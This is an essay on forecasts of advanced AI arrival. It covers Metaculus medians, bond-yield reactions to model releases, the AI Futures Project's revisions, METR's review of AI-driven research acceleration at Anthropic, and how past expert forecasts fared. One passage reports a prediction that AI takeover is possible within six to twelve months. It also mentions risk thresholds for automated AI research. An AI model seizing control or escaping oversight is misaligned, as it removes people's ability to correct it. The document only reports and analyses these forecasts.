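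In October 2026, the median stood between September and November 2027 for the fourth time in four years. It had been in that range in December 2022, late 2024 and October 2025, with less time left until the forecast date each time. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace in November 2026, so the October 2026 reading can't reflect any response to it.

### Bond yields on release dates

Financial markets have a price every trading day, so researchers can measure the reaction to a release more exactly than they can on Metaculus. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) used US government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it matures, so the yield falls when the price rises.

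They chose bonds because the payments are fixed, whereas a share price also depends on what a company will earn. In the standard theory, investors have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer, and none if they expect it to kill them, so either expectation should raise interest rates. Uncertainty should lower rates, because people save more when they don't know what is coming.

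The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi added up the daily changes in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after it, then did the same with 15 days on each side. Many windows overlapped, especially in 2025, so they used a regression in which a day could fall within the windows of several releases.

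Yields fell, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began 10 to 15 days before the release. The early start could reflect a leak, since outside testers often have a model before the public does, or a trend unrelated to the model.

Andrews and Farboodi checked how often chance would produce such a result by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. After a correction for testing many kinds of bond, random dates produced a result as extreme as the 15-day one about 4% of the time (p = 0.039) and as extreme as the 30-day one 13% of the time. When they instead kept the release dates and shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days, the figures were 8% and 15%. The evidence for a fall is fairly good over 15 days and weak over 30.

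In an earlier version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi used 15 releases from five laboratories, all in 2023 and 2024, and also found that yields fell. MIT Sloan's summary of that version incorrectly describes bond prices as falling, since prices rise when yields fall.

### What Metaculus adds to the bond study

Andrews and Farboodi also used Metaculus's median for the harder question to judge whether each release was good or bad news about the pace of AI. Over the 15 trading days on each side of a release, the median date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13.

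If the median were equally likely to move earlier or later after a release, it would move earlier after at least 17 of 30 releases 29% of the time, so a major release is a poor guide to which way the median will move. This is what one would expect if forecasters anticipated most releases and were disappointed by them about as often as they were impressed.

However, the count contains fewer than 30 separate observations because some of the windows overlap. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro a day later. Their six-week windows are nearly the same, so the same move in the median determines the label for all three.

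Bond yields moved differently around good and bad news. Around the 17 releases with an earlier median, yields fell more than average, with a corrected p-value of 0.007 for the 15-day window. There was no sign of any effect around the other 13, where the p-value was 0.976. In the short window, larger moves towards an early date on Metaculus also went with larger falls in yields. The rank correlation for ten-year inflation-protected bonds was 0.61, where 1 means the two orderings are identical. In the 30-day window it was 0.22, too low to distinguish from chance.

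Bond traders have a great deal of money at stake and Metaculus users have almost none, so the agreement suggests that the median's short-run moves contain some information about AI and don't only reflect who happened to visit. Both groups may also have responded to something else. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4 came out, and investors rushed into government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found much the same pattern when they left out any single date. When they left out two or three, the direction stayed the same, though the result was sometimes no longer statistically significant. The direction also stayed the same when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

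The meaning of the fall in yields is more contentious. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi consider these numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

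Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue for nearly the opposite interpretation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. In their view, faster growth would raise tax revenue and make American government debt safer, so good news about AI should raise bond prices. They estimate that if markets fully priced in an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth, the value of the debt would rise by $1.3 trillion and yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. At that rate, only about 0.014 points of extra growth would lower yields by a tenth of a point. Andrews and Farboodi reply that if this were right, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around the releases, and it mostly didn't.

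Other economists have suggested that AI would enrich people who already own shares and save much of what they earn, which would raise the demand for safe bonds. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell when companies kept a model's parameters private and rose when they let anyone download them. If that holds up, investors were responding partly to who would profit from a model, not only to how soon general AI would arrive.

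None of these explanations accounts for why yields didn't react to bad news. If an earlier date lowers yields, a later one should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news wasn't really bad, and checked this against another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. Around the 13 releases where the harder question's median moved later, the forecast chance of that rose three times, fell once and otherwise stayed the same. Around the other 17, it rose seven times and fell once. Most of those changes came in 2022 and 2023, because by the autumn of 2023 the forecast was above 95% and had little room to rise.

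The choice of question could also affect whether a release is labeled good or bad news. From October 2025 to June 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved eight months later, while the median for the general AI system moved four months earlier.

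## How named forecasters and expert panels revised in 2025 and 2026

Few Metaculus users explain their revisions, so readers have to use dates and the number of forecasters to guess why the median moved. Small teams often publish their reasons: they may have learned something new about AI, rebuilt the model that turns their evidence into dates, or begun to forecast a slightly different event. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts for all three reasons between April 2025 and November 2026.

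The table gives the median dates of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. A superhuman coder is similar to an automated coder but somewhat more capable.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder: late 2029 | Automated coder: early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 | Automated coder: mid-2030 | New data and a faster assumed trend |
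| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: end of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher: about 2030 | New method, and a new condition |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

### A new model, and a confusion in the press

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the difference came from the team becoming less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. This speed-up compounds because faster research produces better coding systems sooner, so a modest cut to the assumed speed-up can delay the forecast date by years.

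The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's. The old model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's personal median was 2030 because he had allowed for possible mistakes in the model. He had therefore made part of the correction himself, months before the team rebuilt the model. After the rebuild, his median for the automated coder was early 2032.

Newspapers reported a much larger change. In January 2026 the Croatian news site tportal, in *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, reported that the "doom timeline" had moved back by several years. It compared the scenario's 2027 date for superintelligence with a new date of about 2034. But 2027 was the team's old modal year, and the new dates were medians. The launch essay, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The tportal article also quotes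 Kokotajlo as saying that the team's estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out, and that his own estimate was now around 2030.

A forecaster who publishes the most likely arrival date (the mode) one day and the median the next can seem to postpone AI without changing their mind. For example, if the remaining wait has a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a median of three years and quartiles of about 1.75 and 5.1 years, the mode is only 1.6 years away. Switching from the mode to the median would then appear to delay AI by 17 months.

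The press also seems to have confused Lifland's forecasts with Kokotajlo's. Until January, the model's website showed results for Lifland's assumptions by default, and his dates were later than Kokotajlo's. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the team's correction, published on 27 January, the site switched to Kokotajlo's assumptions to reduce public confusion. The summary describes the changes in both men's medians as gradual.

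### April 2026: faster progress in coding

Three months after publishing the model, the team reversed direction and moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for an AI as good as the best human experts at nearly all mental work also moved about a year and a half earlier.

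Most of Kokotajlo and Lifland's reasons for revising came from METR's time horizon. METR had released a new version of the measure that showed a faster trend, and three newly tested models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Both men had assumed that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to four months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

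Kokotajlo made that last change because he had changed his opinion about which score would correspond to the milestone, not because of new data. The definition of an automated coder stayed the same, and METR had measured nothing at horizons close to a year.

Lowering the requirement from three years to one probably had less effect than the faster trend. It removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new pace. Going from a two-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about ten doublings, which is 55 months at the old pace and 40 at the new one, so the faster trend saves about 15 months. This arithmetic is rough because the team's model lets the doublings themselves speed up. Lifland's median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although he isn't listed as having lowered the requirement, which also suggests that the faster trend caused most of the revision.

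Kokotajlo also cited evidence from outside the benchmark. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers the team respected at AI companies kept predicting, in private as well as in public, that AI would soon automate their work. He gave their claims a little weight, noting that many other researchers expected this to take longer.

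### August 2026: a new method with nearly the same answer

The team's August update barely changed the dates, but much of the reasoning was new. The forecasters had become dissatisfied with the time horizon because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

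The method assumes that the uplift's excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August, assumed that the excess doubles every five months, and took an uplift of 20 as the level of an automated coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of about May 2028, almost exactly his April median.

The forecast date is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting level. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date slips by about a year, to May 2029. If the excess over normal speed doubles every 3.5 months, the date becomes November 2027. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which suggests a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he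 deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

In August the team also changed what it was forecasting. Until then it hadn't settled whether its dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, and some members had assumed they didn't. From August all the forecasts were conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who agrees with the team about the technology but thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely would therefore expect later dates.

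### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. They wrote a report of about 100 pages and published a shortened version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

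The estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before rests largely on the company's capability index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that from October 2025 the index rose 1.9 times as fast as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 because the confidence interval does not account for uncertainty about the index itself.

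Some of those doubts suggest a smaller speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving faster than on the rest of a researcher's job. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. But METR also saw a risk that further automation could raise the pace again.

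Someone who saw only the public models might have missed the change. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public record could be read as a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in speed. METR also had scores for three internal models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 system card, without including the newest of those three models.

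The cause of the acceleration matters more than its size for forecasts of automated research. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

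Naam is less convinced. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could account for much of the acceleration, and he argues that part of Anthropic's public improvement came from catching up with its rivals. The economists' finding doesn't directly contradict METR's, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. But if those inputs caused most of the acceleration, the 80% is too high.

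In staff surveys, users of the best internal model reported that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly in informal Slack polls. Even if the answers were right, the twelvefold gain for individuals had produced only a twofold gain for the company. METR also heard that AI was mostly assisting researchers rather than making important contributions by itself.

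METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within a year. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its own conclusions depended on that evidence. It acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole.

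Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. Naam called the redactions irresponsible because OpenAI had published far more about its own research. Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them, and he suggested that Congress demand the full version.

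Forecasters outside Anthropic have to rely on METR's judgement of the hidden evidence. That judgement deserves more trust than a company's launch post, because METR had no model to sell and had access that other outsiders lack. But nobody else can check the 80% figure for mistakes, and the forecasts that followed depended heavily on it.

METR also assessed whether Anthropic's models had reached the company's early warning threshold, the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic had reported that they had not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

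### How the AI Futures Project turned a speed-up into a date

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Adding 80% of METR's extra 0.9 to 1 gives roughly this figure. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

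The 1.7 figure describes the overall pace of progress, so it implies that employees are well over 1.7 times as productive. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase when employees work faster.

The team then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
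| Continue the rise in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in Anthropic's published levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The team's full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

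The paired dates come from different assumptions. For research taste, they depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about its inputs.

The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them use Anthropic's figures from the same few months. If the company's staff overestimate their uplift, or if a burst of unusual progress ends, several of the dates will move later.

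The team got the February date by applying Bayes' rule directly. The full model generates thousands of possible histories of AI, and the team kept only those that matched METR's estimate. Under the model, that estimate had less than a 4% chance, so the model may be wrong and the few histories that remained may not resemble the real future. In a typical remaining history, AI's research taste matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the team also required a speed-up of just 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Lifland and his colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion, and they warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors.

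All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They called METR's report the largest single influence on these forecasts. Lifland's median had been about 2030, so he moved it roughly three years earlier within three months.

In August the team had judged that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario. In November it judged that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The November judgement concerns only that speed-up, whereas the August one averaged many indicators. The team had grounds for giving the speed-up more weight than, say, public interest in AI, because it drives the scenario's later chapters.

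### Who else revised, and who thought the revision late

After the report came out, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the organisation from which METR grew, gave three days of talks on the situation. According to Zvi's later post on the reactions, Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast Christiano appeared on, also moved his forecast to earlier dates.

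Zvi made only minor changes. He based his complaint that the others were late partly on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 and came out six weeks before METR's report. He found it odd that METR's staff had expected so little. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures team also uses, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

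The averaging rule partly supports his complaint. A forecaster who took the system card seriously should have expected METR to find something similar, and so made most of the revision in September and a small further one in November, when METR confirmed it. The AI Futures team gave its 4% estimate in August, before the card came out, so the estimate doesn't show whether they ignored the card. But they published no new forecast dates between August and November.

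But Anthropic's figures described the overall speed-up, while METR added an outside estimate of how much of it came from AI, along with a search for bottlenecks. A speed-up caused by a burst of hiring would have given little reason to expect a machine that replaces researchers, whereas one caused by AI is a step in that direction. So someone who had believed Anthropic's numbers all along but doubted that AI was the cause could reasonably have made a large revision in November.

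Zvi also worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not by much, and said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His median must therefore fall in 2028, probably within a year of the AI Futures team's.

### Evidence of shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google

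Naam did not shift his forecast earlier or later with the others, because he thinks they rely on the wrong measurements. In the company data he uses, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI at an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

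A gap in level doesn't necessarily delay the milestones by much. A factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each. Naam accepts the arithmetic but argues that the doublings are also slow. From June to October, OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. At those success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

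Both descriptions can be accurate. An agent that learns to finish many long tasks may still fail one short task in five, because some kinds of work remain hard for it. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run and serve its models. The 80% horizon matters more to a forecaster who thinks a laboratory can hand over its research only when AI is reliable at everything, while the average matters more to one who expects researchers to use the agents where they are good and discard the failures.

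Naam's figures are also compatible with METR's twofold speed-up, because METR found that AI was mainly helping people rather than working alone. The figures are stronger evidence against the next step of the argument, that the speed-up will continue until people are no longer needed.

### Why panels and surveys move less

In LEAP's spring 2026 round, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A panellist who sees an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and whose median date is 2050 if it does arrive by then, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

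When the panel answered, almost six months before METR published, its dates were already some twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's, a gap that the timing can't explain. Part of the gap comes from the two groups forecasting different milestones. LEAP's AGI covers most non-physical occupations, whereas the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher has to be good at only one kind of job, in the companies best placed to build it. News from inside Anthropic is therefore much more directly relevant to the AI Futures Project's milestone than to LEAP's.

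Pooling also makes a panel's forecast slower to change. If the panel publishes the median of its members' dates, that median does not change when members who already expected AGI before the median date move from 2030 to 2027.

The AI Futures Project's handful of forecasters share a model, read the same reports and discuss each other's assumptions, so one new estimate can move all of them at once, as METR's did. The team therefore responds quickly, but its members' agreement shouldn't count as several independent opinions. Members of a large panel are more likely to read different things, and some will not have looked at the latest report when they receive the questionnaire.

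Surveys of researchers show the same slow revision over a longer period. The table gives AI Impacts' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence for each survey year.

| Year of fieldwork | 50% chance by | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |

The date researchers forecast moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, even though the 2022 group answered in the summer, just after Metaculus's median for weakly general AI had fallen from 2036 to 2029 in about two months. It moved by another thirteen years when the next group answered in October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out. Researchers may have been unimpressed by the papers that excited Metaculus users in the spring of 2022, or the Metaculus median may have fallen more because of newcomers than because of the papers.

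The wording of a question can change a forecast more than a year of news does. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people, rather than every task. The combined forecast for occupations was 2116, nearly seventy years later than the forecast for tasks, although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks.

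## How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Nobody can grade a forecast of when weakly general AI will arrive until it does, but many forecasts of test scores, company revenues and specific AI achievements can now be checked. Most forecasters expected too little progress on test scores. Several of the dates the Metaculus crowd gave for weakly general AI have passed without a result.

### Test scores since 2021

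In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked professional forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasting site Hypermind hosted the questions, each with a $5,000 prize pool. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's own group had released. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them, and the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the actual result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, they predicted 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. Both results were far out in the upper tails of the forecasters' distributions.

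The forecasters' miss on MATH was partly bad luck. Minerva, the system that scored 50.3%, came out on the day the forecasts resolved. If they had resolved a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution they could draw.

Neither excuse applies to a separate forecast that Steinhardt bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety forecast the MATH score for 2026, with no limit on the width of its distribution, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile. The group therefore saw about a one-in-four chance of a higher score by 2026, but a system reached 50.3% in 2022.

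Progress was faster than predicted on some benchmarks, but scores on adversarial CIFAR-10 rose somewhat more slowly than the forecasters expected. This benchmark measures whether a program still recognises pictures that someone has altered to fool it.

The next year's forecasts were better. By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had registered. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median was 72.5% when, by Steinhardt's estimate, combining two published methods would already have given 74.2%. One reader asked whether the cause was old forecasts that nobody had updated.

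### The 2022 tournament and the mathematics olympiad

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a reading test with long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
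|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard. Both the experts and the superforecasters had thought this very unlikely, though the experts had given it almost four times the probability that the superforecasters had.

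The errors in the four rows are related, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. A forecaster who missed those advances would have been wrong in every row. The forecasters weren't simply sceptical about new technology, since the same people expected too much from green technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

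Individual participants were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still wasn't clearly more accurate than the formula. This result covers all 38 questions, many about quantities that change slowly, so it doesn't show that extending the trend would have predicted the olympiad result.

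### A survey of people who expected AI soon

Forecasters with a strong interest in AI did much better on 2025. Around the start of that year, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
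| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
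| Americans who name computers and technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines the reasons people gave. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but the companies did publish them.

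The revenue forecast was the largest underestimate. The survey's starting value was out of date, since the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was far too low. Even respondents who expected AI to outperform human workers within a few years underestimated how fast customer spending on it would grow, and they overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

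### The LEAP panel against 2026

LEAP draws on a broader group, and its members' forecasts for 2026 proved too low well before the year ended. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the panel's forecasts, including his own, with what happened. In the second half of 2025, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

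The 94% score makes Todd's error look slightly larger than it was. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). If many of the old answers were wrong, no system could have scored 94% on the old version. But the 40% score came before that revision and was already above Todd's forecast for a year later. The AI Digest's respondents had predicted exactly 40% for that date, more than half a year before Todd made his forecast, so the information needed for a better forecast was available.

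Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert on the panel predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, whereas Todd puts the score at 53% by the end of 2025.

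A reader's comment on the institute's post suggests how both figures could be right. The hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five (33%), and solving eight would give 53%, so Todd's figure could come from another model or another quarter's problems. It could also be a mix-up, because *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives 53% as the best score on medium problems and 0% as the best on hard ones. In that case, 53% would be the wrong number to compare with the panel's forecasts.

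The forecasts were too low in either case, since 33% is more than twice the experts' median of 14% for 2026 and ten points above Todd's 23%. But with only 15 problems, each is worth almost seven percentage points, so a few lucky solutions would make a large difference. The experts' median amounts to about two problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so the number solved by at least one model rose from three to five.

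The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon went out of date while the survey was still open. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. Todd had forecast 6 hours and thinks that is on track.

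Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd reports that it had passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he chose numbers about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that rose from 2% to 4% should later rise from 10% to 20% in about the same time, not from 10% to 12%. He writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts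 improved afterwards.

### Famous problems in mathematics

Forecasts about research mathematics may be off by the most years. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. The survey's examples of such problems included the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its experts expected this sooner, with a median chance of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

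In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not formally validated it, and Todd says this could take several years. If the proof holds, the researchers' median was 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

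### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts has asked researchers about specific milestones since 2016, when 352 of them gave dates for 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. By his count, the researchers' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which he considers exactly right. Only one milestone fell outside their 90% ranges. AI had not beaten the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds*, though the researchers had been 90% sure it would have by then.

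AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, mostly with different people, and the answers were much less accurate. Alexander counts nine milestones that AI reached earlier than the new group's median and none that it reached later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey, met five of the milestones. The researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years. They also expected AI to win at top-level poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten a World Series champion in 2019.

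The count of nine to nothing is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks. The earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024, and Alexander graded them in mid-2023. No forecast from that round could yet have turned out too early, so any errors he found had to be forecasts that were too late. The five milestones that ChatGPT met within months and the poker answer are better evidence.

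Alexander's explanation is that many respondents choose a length of time that sounds about right for a hard problem, whatever the current year. The median shift between the surveys was three years later. It would have been six years if everyone answered this way, and zero if everyone had a fixed date in mind. On this account the 2016 group was partly lucky, because "about six years away" happened to be a good answer for many language tasks in 2016 but a bad one by 2022.

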